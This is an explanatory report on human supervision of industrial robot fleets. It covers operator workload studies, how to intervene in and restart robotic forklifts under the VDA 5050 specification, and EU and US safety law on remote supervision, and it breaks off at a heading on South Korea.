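The cause of Waymo's backlog also applies to factories, because robots with the same software are likely to ask the same question when they meet the same problem. The numbers from the Waymo case don't carry over, because a factory is a closed site without passengers, its managers can stop sending new jobs, and somebody can often walk over to a stuck robot. However, a power cut in a factory could also disable the Wi-Fi, and then the calls might not reach the operator at all. Waymo's accounts don't give the number of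 requests or the response times, so they can't confirm the queueing formula.

Stanford CIS, a research centre, points out that photographs of the power cut show some robotaxis blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first. Such blocking is even more likely in a narrow warehouse aisle, where the first robot to call may be unable to move until the one in front has gone. Answering calls in the order they arrive would then waste the operator's time.

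### What experiments with operators found

Most experiments on supervising several robots use students and simulations. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), 22 people, mainly university students, watched three or six simulated robots follow routes on a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to leave its route. Six seconds later, it either corrected itself or stopped completely, unless the participant had already redirected it. Each participant supervised both three and six robots, with and without warning icons beside the map.

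When participants supervised six robots during the two-and-a-half-minute task, the median number of robots that stopped completely was two without warnings and zero with them. Warnings also made participants about two seconds faster at redirecting a robot when they supervised six, and about one second faster when they supervised three. More robots corrected themselves when participants had six robots and no warnings, probably because participants noticed them too late to step in.

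These warnings were never false, and Bahodi and colleagues spaced the problems evenly to avoid a queue. The experiment therefore doesn't cover an alarm flood, in which more alarms arrive than a person can read. Requests did pile up during the San Francisco power cut, but outsiders can't see how the individual agents coped.

Supervising more robots may also lead operators to trust them too much. Participants in the experiment rated the robots as more capable when supervising six, although all the robots followed the same rules. This impression had some basis, because the total number of problems stayed the same, so each of the six robots went wrong less often. But an operator who sees less of each robot could also conclude, without good reason, that it needs less watching.

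Researchers call the resulting lack of attention complacency. If the operator also accepts wrong advice from the software, they call it automation bias. For example, if a robot has prompted an operator 50 times to confirm that an aisle is clear, and it was clear each time, the operator may approve the 51st request with little checking.

Failures can reduce people's trust in a robot. Bahodi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 81.3% of people helped a robot if they hadn't seen it fail, but only 59.4% helped after it had made two major errors. False alarms also reduce trust, so operators may learn to ignore a system that warns them too readily.

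In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise one simulated robot as it explored tunnels, and to give it new waypoints when they thought it was in difficulty. Novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they intervened and how they decided to. A fan-out figure measured with experts may therefore not hold for a new employee.

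Operators can receive alerts through touch as well as on a screen. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared the two for operators who monitored autonomous ground and aerial vehicles. Touch alerts, alone or combined with visual ones, improved awareness without adding to workload. The study measured awareness and workload with rating questionnaires, so the result may not mean that operators miss fewer hazards.

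*GAZELOAD A Multimodal Eye-Tracking Dataset for Mental Workload in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) contains eye-tracking data on 26 people from a university who alternated between watching physical industrial robots and correcting their faults. They rated their own mental workload after each part of the session. Such data could eventually help software detect that an operator is overloaded and send new calls to a colleague. But the participants were 23 years old on average and worked for about an hour, so the data can't show how attention holds up over an eight-hour shift.

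The eight people at Volvo's truck plant are the only factory staff in any of these studies. Brorsson and colleagues report that the four production workers among them mentioned having to monitor the robots constantly. These workers received deliveries and didn't supervise the fleet, but their comment suggests that some supervision can fall on people who aren't counted in the staffing ratio.

Much larger numbers come from military research. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a field exercise designed to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. Such an operator gives orders for a whole mission rather than freeing individual robots. In the earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person controlled one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles.

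Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom, as well as overload, can reduce an operator's awareness. A plant that cuts its calls to two or three per shift will have no queue, but its operator may take longer to notice and understand each call. Remote operators in established services either watch camera feeds for long periods or respond to alerts, according to *Attune* (2026). Responding to alerts allows larger fleets, but the operator has to work out what happened before each one.

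### Robots that ask for help only when they need it

If a person can't watch every robot, the robots or their software have to decide when to ask for help. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gave this problem its standard form, interactive fleet learning. Robots that share one learned policy ask a much smaller group of people for help, and the policy learns from what those people do. A successful correction can therefore prevent later calls from across the fleet.

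Hoque and colleagues measure success by the return on human effort:

(M / N) × R / (1 + H)

Here M is the number of people, N the number of robots, R the number of tasks the fleet completes, and H the total time people spend helping. A method scores well if the fleet completes many tasks with little human help.

The method gives every robot a priority score. Stuck robots come first, then those whose policy outputs are uncertain, then those likely to get stuck soon. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free. Each person also stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching.

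In the early phase, the method leaves stuck robots waiting because the policy is still so poor that they would soon get stuck again if freed. People can improve the policy more by showing other robots what to do. A plant with a new type of robot also has to choose between freeing stuck robots and training others, but it can't leave a robot stuck in a main aisle.

Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots sharing ten supervisors, and their method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of its competitors. The supervisors were programs, and the researchers assumed that they always knew what was going on and could switch between robots instantly. People need time to switch, and they lose track of robots, which caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. The ratio of ten robots per supervisor is therefore weak evidence of how many robots a person can supervise.

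In a second test, two people helped four physical robot arms push a small cube to a target. The method still performed better, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that people may choose different pushes that work equally well. The policy learns from these varied examples, so it registers uncertainty even when the robot doesn't need help.

Newer systems require less work from people, or require it later. People still corrected Wang and colleagues' 16 robots, but in the 96-robot experiment they provided only resets and labels. These interactions are simpler, but every attempt still requires one, so the number of interactions grows with the fleet.

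ROSA, the system that runs robots' policies on shared processors, includes a monitoring model. Jiang and colleagues describe how it regularly checks the robot's camera images to determine whether the task is progressing. After a failure, the robot can try again, or the planning model can receive a description of the failure. The system calls a person only after repeated failures. This should shorten the queue, but only if the monitoring model detects failures, because the system won't call anyone about a badly packed box that the model mistakes for a good one.

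Suppliers have begun to advertise robots that can ask for help. Robots from Walden Robotics, which separated from Toyota's research institute in January 2026, have worked full production shifts alongside people since May. *Data centers to factory floors* (Stevens, 2026) describes them as robots that know when to ask for help. To work out how many of them one operator can supervise, a buyer needs to know how many times per hour each robot calls for help, how long each call takes, and how many calls came in during the busiest hour so far.

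The buyer also needs to know how often robots fail to call when they should. In the queue example, a stricter threshold could halve the calls from 50 to 25 an hour and cut the mean wait to 43 seconds. If we assume that one in ten of the suppressed calls was necessary, robots would make five mistakes every two hours without asking anyone, and the waiting times would still look excellent.

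## How can a person step in, and what must the design provide?

People sometimes have to step in when no robot has called for help. Suppose 40 forklifts like Cao's are moving through a hall, and a floor worker walks into a robot-only aisle to pick up a box that fell off a pallet. The nearest forklift is 40 metres away and driving towards the worker at 1.6 metres per second, so it will arrive in 25 seconds unless something stops it. Two more forklifts are in the aisle, and the released paths of another three lead into it. These numbers and the reaction times below are assumptions.

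### What the worker, the technician and the operator can do

The worker can see the nearest forklift, but not the three about to turn into the aisle. The best response is usually to walk out, if the exit is close enough. The worker has no access to the orchestration system and can't reach a forklift's emergency stop button until the forklift is dangerously close.

A technician at the end of the aisle can see both the worker and the forklifts. The technician can shout a warning, press a stop button if the aisle has one, and later check on foot that everyone has left. But nobody on the floor can tell where each forklift will go next.

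A remote operator can see the positions and released paths of all 40 forklifts, and can pause them or keep them out of the aisle. But the worker doesn't appear on the screen. The first sign of trouble may be a report that something has entered a forklift's protective field, which could be either the worker or the box.

Suppose the plant has stop buttons at both ends of the aisle, connected by radio to the forklifts' safety controllers, and engineers have built and checked the radio link as a safety function. If the technician presses a button after five seconds and the signal takes another half-second, the nearest forklift stops after about 11 metres, still 29 metres from the worker.

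If the technician phones the operator instead, the operator has to answer, find out which aisle to clear and select the right forklifts. If this takes 25 seconds, the nearest forklift will already have reached the worker, and only its own scanner could have stopped it. The call may still keep out the three forklifts that haven't yet turned into the aisle.

### From a changed task to a restart

The table lists interventions from the narrowest to a stop of the whole fleet, then manual driving and restarting, which usually follow a stop. The delays are estimates that assume a healthy network and an operator who already has the right screen open.

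| Intervention | Who can use it | Channel | Likely delay | Effect of a lost message | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a task | Operator | Orchestration system | Seconds to minutes, if running work finishes first | Robot carries on with the old task | Late parts, or more robots in a crowded area |
| Pause one robot | Operator, or anyone near a robot with a pause button | Wi-Fi, or the button | About a second, plus braking | Robot keeps driving | Blocked aisle or fire door |
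| Cancel one order | Operator | Wi-Fi | A second or more, longer if the robot first drives to a node | Robot keeps its order | Load left halfway to its destination |
| Close a zone | Operator | Wi-Fi, to every robot | Several seconds | Some robots still enter | Robots inside stop where they are |
| Pause the fleet | Operator or shift manager | Wi-Fi, to every robot | Several seconds, including confirmation | Some robots keep moving among the stopped ones | Blocked exits and crossings across the site |
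| Emergency stop | Anyone who can reach a button | Robot's own circuit, or a separate safety link | Time to reach the button, plus braking | On a well-designed link, robots stop | Shifted or dropped load, or a humanoid that falls |
| Drive by hand | Trained technician, or a remote driver if the robot allows it | Controls on the robot, or a video link | A minute or more on foot | Robot should stop if a remote driver loses the link | Collision with something the driver can't see |
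| Restart | People the site has authorised | Screen, or a reset at the robot | Seconds remotely, minutes on foot | Robot stays where it is | Robot moves towards someone still inside |

The smallest intervention affects a single action. If a forklift fails to pick up a pallet, VDA's specification lets it keep the failed action open and wait for someone to decide whether to retry or give up. Retrying makes sense if a sensor misread the pallet, but not if the pallet is crooked and about to fall.

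Pausing the fleet sounds like one command, but it usually takes many. In the layout that the specification suggests, each robot has its own topic for immediate commands, so the orchestration system has to send 40 messages. If each message has an independent 1% chance of getting lost (an assumed figure), the probability that all of them arrive is

0.99^40 = 67%

About one time in three, at least one forklift would keep driving. Receiving the pause command twice has no further effect, so the system can repeat it until every forklift reports that it has paused. If losses are independent, a second round raises the probability that every forklift has received the command to 99.6%. In practice they often aren't, because a forklift in a patch of bad reception may miss both messages. The screen should therefore show "38 of 40 paused" and the last known positions of the other two.

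A fleet pause also doesn't stop any forklift that a technician is driving by hand, because the specification doesn't let the orchestration system send pause commands to it. Somebody has to alert the technician by radio or with a signal in the hall.

Closing the aisle normally takes two messages per robot, one with the new set of zones and one to activate it. At the same loss rate, all 80 messages arrive on the first attempt only 45% of the time. A plant can prepare by loading a second set of zones, with the aisle closed, onto every robot in advance. The operator then only has to activate that set, which halves the number of messages and means no one has to draw a zone in a hurry.

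For an emergency stop that covers an area, the robots must halt whenever they lose the radio signal. Otherwise, a broken radio could leave them moving. The drawback is that a radio fault stops the whole area even when nobody is in danger.

### HECTOR's four kinds of request

Operators can also direct a whole fleet without commanding individual robots. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HECTOR*, describe a system that accepts four kinds of request:

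- Start a new mission, by voice, text or template.
- Cancel a mission.
- Change a mission's deadline or priority.
- Assign particular robots to a mission.

The software divides each mission into tasks, forms teams of robots and plans their work. Each team has a leader that passes on instructions, so the operator doesn't have to deal with every robot. The screen shows a map, the order of the tasks and a timeline for each team.

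In a human-in-the-loop simulation, an operator supervised 80 robots in an open area of 260 by 42 metres. The robots made deliveries, searched for targets and surrounded moving ones. They completed 32 tasks, made up of 482 subtasks, in three minutes. Meanwhile, the operator added tasks, cancelled one, gave another a higher priority and moved individual robots between teams. The software replanned 12 times, taking at most 0.87 seconds each time.

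After 140 seconds, the operator made two conflicting requests. One raised the priority of a task, while the other assigned ten robots to a different task, which left too few robots of that type for the first task. HECTOR displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose which request to follow. The operator chose the one that raised the priority.

A separate comparison used 80 robots, 30 tasks and 450 subtasks. HECTOR completed them in 184 seconds, with an average planning time of 0.46 seconds. A conventional optimisation method that assigned every robot individually took 328 seconds, with an average planning time of 90 seconds. A third method finished in 182 seconds even though computing one of its plans took 416 seconds, so the completion times can't include all of the planning.

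The simulated area lacked a factory's narrow aisles, loading stations and pedestrians. A second, more realistic simulation used 12 drones in disaster relief. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the operator's workload, but their account of the three-minute run includes at least eight requests, about one every 20 seconds. That pace would be hard to keep up for a whole shift.

HECTOR's requests would not have protected the worker in the aisle. The software replans in under a second, but it doesn't interrupt tasks that robots have already begun. Cancelling the deliveries in the aisle would keep more forklifts from coming, but it would not stop those already working there. Letting robots finish their tasks makes sense for most changes of plan, but a plant using such a system would also need a separate way to stop them at once.

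### Separate supervisors for robots and fleet

Supervision can also have two levels. In *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, a local supervisor can oversee one robot, while a fleet supervisor handles problems that involve several. The fleet supervisor doesn't routinely overrule the local one.

Before a person is called, the robot tries to solve the problem itself and then requests help from another robot. If that fails, the fleet software tries to reassign the task. In one example, a robot's gripper weakens while it is carrying a heavy load. The robot uses up its limit of two attempts and 30 seconds, finds no other robot able to help or take over, and calls the fleet supervisor.

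In this proposal, too, work already in progress continues when a supervisor withdraws one robot's permission to request work from another. The change applies from the next request.

The test simulated the messages between four robots, with 100 runs for each of three designs. The two-level design called the fleet supervisor in 14% of runs, compared with 32% for a central controller. Both completed about the same share of tasks (93% and 94%), but the two-level design took 3.0 seconds to reassign a task or escalate a problem, compared with 2.1 seconds for the central controller.

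In the simulation, no messages were lost and none took longer than half a second. The researchers built the rival designs themselves. Their central controller received every failure before the robot had a chance to recover, which probably explains much of its higher rate of calls. In further runs with 8 and 16 robots, the two-level design completed a larger share of tasks than the central controller (with 16 robots, 88% compared with 81%), but even 16 is well below the 40 in the hall.

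The two levels fit the aisle fairly well. The technician could look after a stopped forklift while the operator kept the others away. But neither role includes responsibility for the aisle itself, which several forklifts and a person share. The plant would have to name someone to decide when to close the aisle and when it is safe to reopen.

*World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) divides decisions between the central software and the vehicle, rather than between people and machines. Whichever has the better information about a piece of equipment decides what happens there. For example, when a vehicle gets close to the equipment, its sensors may provide better information than a central record that is several seconds old. If neither has reliable information, the vehicle stops and waits for clearance.

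They tested this on one simulated case, in which the central software sends two vehicles to a transfer point that is wrongly recorded as ready. Under fixed central control, both vehicles commit to the transfer and are deadlocked after 12 seconds. Under the new scheme, the first vehicle takes over the decision after seven seconds because it is close enough to check. Its sensors correct the central record, the software holds the second vehicle back, and both transfers succeed.

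Markaj and colleagues repeated the case with VDA 5050 messages and got the same result. They set the thresholds by hand, including the distance at which the vehicle takes over, and assumed the program that allocates decisions is reliable. One case with two vehicles shows that the idea can work, but not how often it would help.

The central map shows nobody in the aisle, but the forklift should rely on its scanner if it detects something. The technician may also have told the operator about a worker behind a rack whom the scanner can't yet detect. In that case the operator has better information, even though the forklift is closer. It is therefore safer to let either the operator or the forklift trigger a stop than to let whichever is closer control whether the forklift keeps driving.

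Transferring control also takes time. Markaj and colleagues note that a deadlock can arise if one side has given up a decision and the other hasn't yet accepted it. They propose an acknowledgement to prevent this, which is just as useful between people. An operator who hands a stopped forklift to a technician should remain responsible until the technician has confirmed which forklift it is.

### Approval before an action, or a veto during it

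An approval rule makes a robot wait until a person agrees, while a veto rule lets it go ahead unless someone objects. The rules differ most when a message is lost or the operator is away from the screen, because the robot then stands still under an approval rule but acts under a veto rule.

VDA's specification supports several kinds of approval besides permission to enter a zone. A robot can wait at a point on its route for a signal from the orchestration system or for someone to press a button on the robot. The integrator can also require a line-guided robot to request permission before leaving its line to avoid an obstacle. If it gets no answer, it stays on the line.

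Withdrawing approval for a detour can create a hazard. Depending on its settings, the robot either stops or returns to its line the way it came. A worker who has stepped in behind it may not expect it to reverse.

People can't approve every routine movement. If each of the 40 forklifts asked to enter the aisle once every five minutes, the operator would get 480 requests an hour. At ten seconds each, that is 80 minutes of work per hour. Software has to answer these requests, and a person should approve only rare decisions that are hard to undo, such as reopening the aisle after someone has been inside.

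A veto suits changes that are slow and easy to reverse. Before moving some deliveries from one hall to another, the software could announce the plan and give the operator 30 seconds to object. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, the least time was lost to waiting with the display that worked this way. But the same rule would be dangerous for reopening the aisle, because if the operator had lost the connection, the system would treat their silence as agreement.

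### Stop the aisle or the whole fleet?

A stop limited to the aisle has to include the three forklifts inside it and the three heading there. If it lasts five minutes, the fleet loses 30 minutes of robot time. If all 40 forklifts stop for five minutes, the fleet loses 200 minutes, and some forklifts will probably be left in doorways and crossings far from the worker.

A larger fleet takes longer to restart after an emergency stop. If a technician needs one minute to reach and reset each forklift, six forklifts take six minutes and 40 take 40 minutes. By then the assembly line may have run out of parts, and managers may press the technician to skip checks.

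The narrower stop works only if somebody knows which aisle the worker is in and the system can identify which forklifts can reach it. The operator should stop the whole fleet if the caller is unsure of the location, the map may be wrong, or a forklift in the aisle doesn't confirm within a few seconds that it has stopped. In the last case, the other forklifts may have to make room for people to reach the one that hasn't confirmed.

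Designers can prepare for this by dividing the hall into stop areas that match its gates and fire doors. They can also avoid ending released paths in doorways, so a robot that loses its connection doesn't wait there. A pause can still stop a robot under a fire door, so people nearby need a way to move it without the orchestration system. Volvo's robots have a button on the handle for this.

### Remote or on-site restart

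Restarting is more dangerous than stopping because people have often entered the area since the machines stopped. The screen shows the operator that six forklifts are standing still, but not whether the worker has left, so a technician has to walk the full length of the aisle and look behind the racks and under raised loads. In Goseong, staff told everyone to leave, then restarted the palletiser with a worker still inside.

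Remote restart is reasonable for forklifts outside the closed aisle if the fault didn't affect them and nobody was working on them. It spares technicians long walks and unnecessary trips among the robots. The operator could reopen the aisle only after the technician has confirmed on site that it is empty.

A confirmation by radio can still go wrong if two people entered and the technician knows about only one. Many industrial sites use personal padlocks to prevent this. Everyone who enters puts their own lock on the switch, and the machine can't start until the last person has removed theirs. For the aisle, each person could take a key from a box at the gate, and the area stop would stay active until all the keys were back.

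Software commands are a weaker protection. The VDA 5050 specification includes a hibernation mode, in which a robot drops its order, stands still and no longer has to send state reports. But it can wake by itself at a preset time or if its battery runs critically low. Shutting the robot down is more final because nobody can switch it back on through VDA 5050, but the robot has to be idle first.

If something enters a robot's safety field while the robot is picking up or setting down a load, the robot can pause and then resume automatically once the field is clear. A worker who steps back to get a better view may therefore set the forks moving again without meaning to.

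A stopped robot also keeps its order, because the specification does not allow it to drop one over an error, however serious. A forklift that stopped on its way to the aisle may therefore head there again as soon as somebody clears the fault, even if the box is still on the floor. The operator should check each order before restarting and cancel any that no longer fit the situation.

If a forklift has lost its position, the operator can send it a new one to replace its own estimate. But if the operator confuses two similar aisles, the forklift may start from the wrong place on its map. The technician should confirm the position from a sign or marker on the floor. It is also safer to restart one forklift and watch it drive a few metres before releasing the others.

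### Whose command prevails

Suppose the technician asks the operator to pause a forklift, and a second operator, who sees only a delayed delivery, resumes it. In VDA 5050, a robot is either paused or not, and its report doesn't include who paused it, so one resume command ends the pause for everyone. The orchestration system should keep its own list of everyone who wants the robot to stay paused, and send the resume command only after they have all agreed to let it move.

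According to VDA, a switch on the robot can override a command to pause or resume. Where people rely on the robot's pause button to work near it, plants should turn off the option that lets a remote command end a manual pause.

The specification already resolves some conflicts between overlapping zones in favour of caution. A forbidden zone overrides every other kind, and where two speed limits overlap, the lower one applies. The same principle works for commands. Anyone may add a stop, but only the people who asked for it, or someone who has checked with them, may remove it.

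HECTOR shows the operator a conflict and asks them to choose. This works for deliveries, where a few seconds' delay does little harm, but it would be too slow if one person wanted to stop a forklift and another wanted it to continue. In that case, the system should stop the forklift first and ask afterwards.

Operators can also interfere with each other by accident. If one operator cancels a forklift's order just after a colleague has replaced it, the command could cancel the new one instead. To prevent this, a cancel command can include the order's number. If the number doesn't match the robot's current order, the robot reports a failure and keeps that order. Including the number is optional in VDA 5050, so buyers should check that their orchestration system does it.

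Stopping a robot isn't always the safest choice. If a fire starts while a robotic forklift is blocking the exit, the people inside need it to move. The plant has to decide in advance who is in charge during an emergency and who can move a robot by hand.

### What the screen should show about old data

If the latest report from a forklift is eight seconds old, the forklift may have driven another 12.8 metres. The screen could mark the whole stretch of the released path that the forklift may have reached and show the age of the report beside it, because a dot at the last known position would be misleading.

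Each VDA 5050 message has a timestamp and a number that rises by one with every message on the same topic. If the operator's software receives reports 511 and 513, it can detect that report 512 is missing. The software should also compare the robot's clock with its own, or it may display an old position as current.

The notice that a robot has lost its connection needs special treatment because the robot writes it in advance, so its timestamp is always out of date. If a forklift connected at 6 a.m. and lost contact at 2 p.m., a screen that displayed the timestamp would show the disconnection eight hours too early.

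Robots that plan their own routes send two kinds of path. The longer one covers at least the released part of the order. The shorter one covers the area the robot's sensors can perceive and gives an estimated arrival time for each point, so the operator could see that a forklift is estimated to pass the fallen box in 12 seconds. The screen should draw these paths differently from the unreleased part of the route.

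The operator also needs to know what went wrong. Robots can send an explanation of an error and a suggested remedy in several languages, which helps when the operator and the technician don't share a first language. A technician who reads "Pallet missing at rack 14" knows where to look. But the explanation and remedy are optional, and if the robot sends only an error code, someone may have to call the supplier.

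### Lights and signals on the floor

The worker can't see any of this, and a paused forklift may look exactly like one that has lost power. The drivers at Volvo complained about this kind of uncertainty. A useful signal would distinguish a robot that is about to move, one that is waiting and may restart by itself, and one that will stay still until somebody resets it. It should use three lights that every worker understands rather than a larger set that only technicians can interpret.

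VDA's specification lets the orchestration system command robots to switch on lights or sounds. The system can also define zones where robots perform actions when they enter, cross or leave, such as flashing a warning light before a pedestrian crossing. A robot that has already stored the zone can do this without receiving a message at the right moment, which matters most where reception is poor. Only some robots support such zones.

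A light at the entrance to the aisle could show whether the robotic forklifts have stopped. It should change to "stopped" only after every forklift that could reach the aisle has confirmed that it has stopped, not when the operator clicks the button. If the light loses its connection, it should indicate that forklifts may be moving. Even a correct light shows only that the forklifts were still at that moment, so people who go in need the area stop or a key to keep the forklifts still.

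Signals can also fail when there are too many. If every forklift beeps all day, workers stop noticing, and it is hard to tell from the sound which one is coming. Continuous lights are less intrusive, and designers can reserve sound for a robot that is about to restart. Workers with hearing loss or ear protection need the light as well.

### Logs of an intervention

After the worker has left the aisle, investigators should be able to establish when the technician pressed the button, when each forklift stopped, what the operator's screen showed and who allowed the restart. Under VDA 5050, the orchestration system can send a robot a request to save a log, along with the reason for the request. The robot stores the log and reports the log's name, but the command fails if the robot has no storage space left. The operator should request the logs before the restart, in case later work overwrites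 them.

*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* counts an event record as complete if it identifies who requested an action, which robot carried it out and who was responsible for supervising it. In simulation, the two-level design recorded all three in 98% of events, compared with 84% for the central controller. Part of the gap comes from the design of the central controller's log, which lists the controller instead of the robot that made the request. A plant with central control can avoid this by storing the original request with the command.

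The log should also include stops that turned out to be unnecessary. If the technician mistook a hanging sheet of plastic for a person, the plant may need better lighting in the aisle. If people fear blame for false alarms, they may hesitate when someone really is in danger.

### Fewer interventions, more practice

The plant has good reason to step in less often. If it stops the six forklifts in and near the aisle ten times a day, for five minutes each time, it loses five hours of robot time a day, not counting the robots that queue behind them. In a busy fleet, these queues can turn a short stop into a longer jam.

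Stops also bring people closer to the machines, because somebody has to check loads, reset buttons and free blocked robots. Most of the people in the vehicle accidents described earlier were doing this kind of work. It is better to prevent the need for a stop, for instance by securing loads so that boxes don't fall, or by scheduling a daily break in which workers can clear the aisle safely.

People get worse at things they rarely do. If a worker enters the aisle unexpectedly twice a year and ten operators share the shifts, each operator handles this about once every five years. By then, the screen has probably changed and the operator may have forgotten how to close a zone. None of the experiments with operators lasted long enough to measure this loss of skill, but it is a reasonable concern for any rarely used procedure.

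The equipment can deteriorate unnoticed, too. Suppose an aisle's stop button develops a fault once every ten years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. With yearly tests, a fault goes undetected for six months on average, so the button is out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

A plant can therefore reduce real stops and still practise stopping. In a drill, a trainer could place a dummy in the aisle and measure the time until every forklift confirms that it has stopped. Later drills could add a lost connection, a forklift that doesn't respond or a wrong aisle number given over the radio. Operators and technicians should practise together, since the handover between them is one of the steps most likely to fail.

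Drills reduce output and can cause accidents, so most should use one or two forklifts during a quiet hour, with people standing clear. Once or twice a year, the plant should stop a whole area as it would in an emergency, to find out which exits the robots block and how long it takes to clear them.

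## What does the law require, and who is responsible?

Plants in the EU can still largely decide what a remote operator sees and controls. That will change for new robots on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. The directive assumes that a driver or operator is responsible for a machine's movement, according to a document on the Austrian Parliament's website. The regulation has rules for machines without a driver or operator.

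Some older summaries say the new regulation applies from 14 January. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the EU miscalculated the date and corrected it within days. Robots that reached the EU market lawfully before the regulation applies can stay in use, so many fleets will contain some robots built under the old law and some built under the new one.

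### What the Machinery Regulation requires of the robot

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023) defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machines with a mode in which all essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. The machine and its trailers must also not endanger people, which matters for tugger trains because ISO 3691-4 sets no safety requirements for trailers.

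The control system must perform the safety functions "by itself", even when a remote supervisor gives orders. If a plant wanted its forklifts to rely on ceiling cameras at a blind corner, somebody would have to show that the cameras and their server are part of the forklift's control system.

Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need an outside assessment before sale. Makers of ordinary devices that detect people, such as laser scanners, can do the assessment themselves if they follow recognised standards that cover all the requirements. The Regulation doesn't state whether a trained model that no longer changes after delivery counts as self-evolving.

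Makers also lack some of the standards that would show them how to comply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to limit their liability risk in the meantime by basing their risk assessments on current technical standards and considering the state of science and technology.

### What a remote supervisor may do

An autonomous mobile machine must, "where relevant", have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. But while the function is active, it must give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert them to existing or impending situations that are dangerous or unforeseen and need intervention.

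The supervisory function may only allow the supervisor to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. It may allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices work. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function isn't active.

An operator who restarts six forklifts from a map probably doesn't meet these conditions, because the map doesn't show people in the aisle. Live cameras would probably count as seeing the area indirectly. Anyone who steers a machine remotely is a "driver" under the Regulation, and the machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal doesn't arrive in time.

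The Regulation leaves several questions open for fleets. Read literally, the condition that the supervisor can see the area applies to stopping robots as well as starting them, so a supervisor could not use the remote stop when a camera fails, which may be when it is needed most. Authorities are unlikely to insist on this reading, since the Regulation also requires that nothing impede stopping.

The law's requirements are less clear when the connection is lost. Under VDA 5050, the forklift in the earlier example could drive for another 40 seconds after losing contact. If losing contact makes the supervisory function inactive, the forklift should stop much sooner. A manufacturer could respond that the supervision is non-permanent and that the scanner still works. The Regulation separately requires that a network failure not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that finishes a short, clear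 path might meet that requirement.

The text doesn't mention orchestration either. Assigning a delivery isn't one of the supervisor's three permitted actions, so it presumably belongs to a separate control function, but the Regulation doesn't specify where the supervisory function ends and that one begins. The draft of ISO 3691-4 won't resolve these points because it excludes the supervisory function.

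The law sets no limit on how many robots one person may supervise, but makers must avoid information that overloads the operator and monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. An inspector could cite these rules against a control room where alarms pile up, although neither rule sets a numerical threshold.

### When the AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats AI in a machine as high-risk if the AI is either a safety component or itself the regulated product, and the product needs an outside assessment under the machinery rules. The unanswered question about trained models therefore also affects whether the AI counts as high-risk.

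The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the first condition. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A recital reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that AI does not perform a safety function merely because it is built into a regulated product.

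A vision system that controls whether a forklift brakes for a person is therefore a safety component, while software that shortens delivery routes usually is not. Traffic software could also be one, depending on whether the robots rely on it to avoid hitting people.

Article 14 of the Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to override its output and stop it in a safe state (text published by activeMind.legal). Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority (*EU AI Act human oversight*).

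The Omnibus removed high-risk AI in machinery from the direct scope of Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must reflect include Article 14 but not Article 26. Makers will therefore have to build in the means of oversight, while an employer's duty to staff it properly will have to come from workplace law.

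EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the aim is to reorganise the duties without abolishing them, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. From January 2027 until any new rules take effect, the Machinery Regulation's existing rules apply, including those on self-evolving machines. For example, these machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space.

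The rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to high-risk uses outside product law. These include using software to assign work to people based on their behaviour or to monitor their performance. An orchestration system that assigns jobs only to robots isn't in this group, but one that sends urgent shelves to the fastest pickers might be.

### The United States

US federal law has no counterpart to the supervisory function. Under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that cause or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA has to show that such a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, and that a feasible remedy was available.

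R15.08 is a voluntary standard, so OSHA can't fine a plant simply for ignoring it, but OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry knew of a hazard and had a remedy. Part 3 covers changes such as moving a rack, so a plant that moves one without repeating its risk assessment would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

When a specific federal rule covers the hazard, OSHA uses that rule instead. One rule requires guards on dangerous machine parts. Another, known as lockout/tagout, requires employers to isolate machines from their energy sources before servicing them if an unexpected start could hurt someone. The rule on powered industrial trucks is mostly about drivers, so it fits driverless forklifts poorly.

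OSHA can also cite more than one company at the same site. If an integrator creates a hazard, for example, the agency may cite both the integrator and the company whose employees are exposed to it. States that run their own safety programmes must have rules at least as effective as the federal ones.

### South Korea

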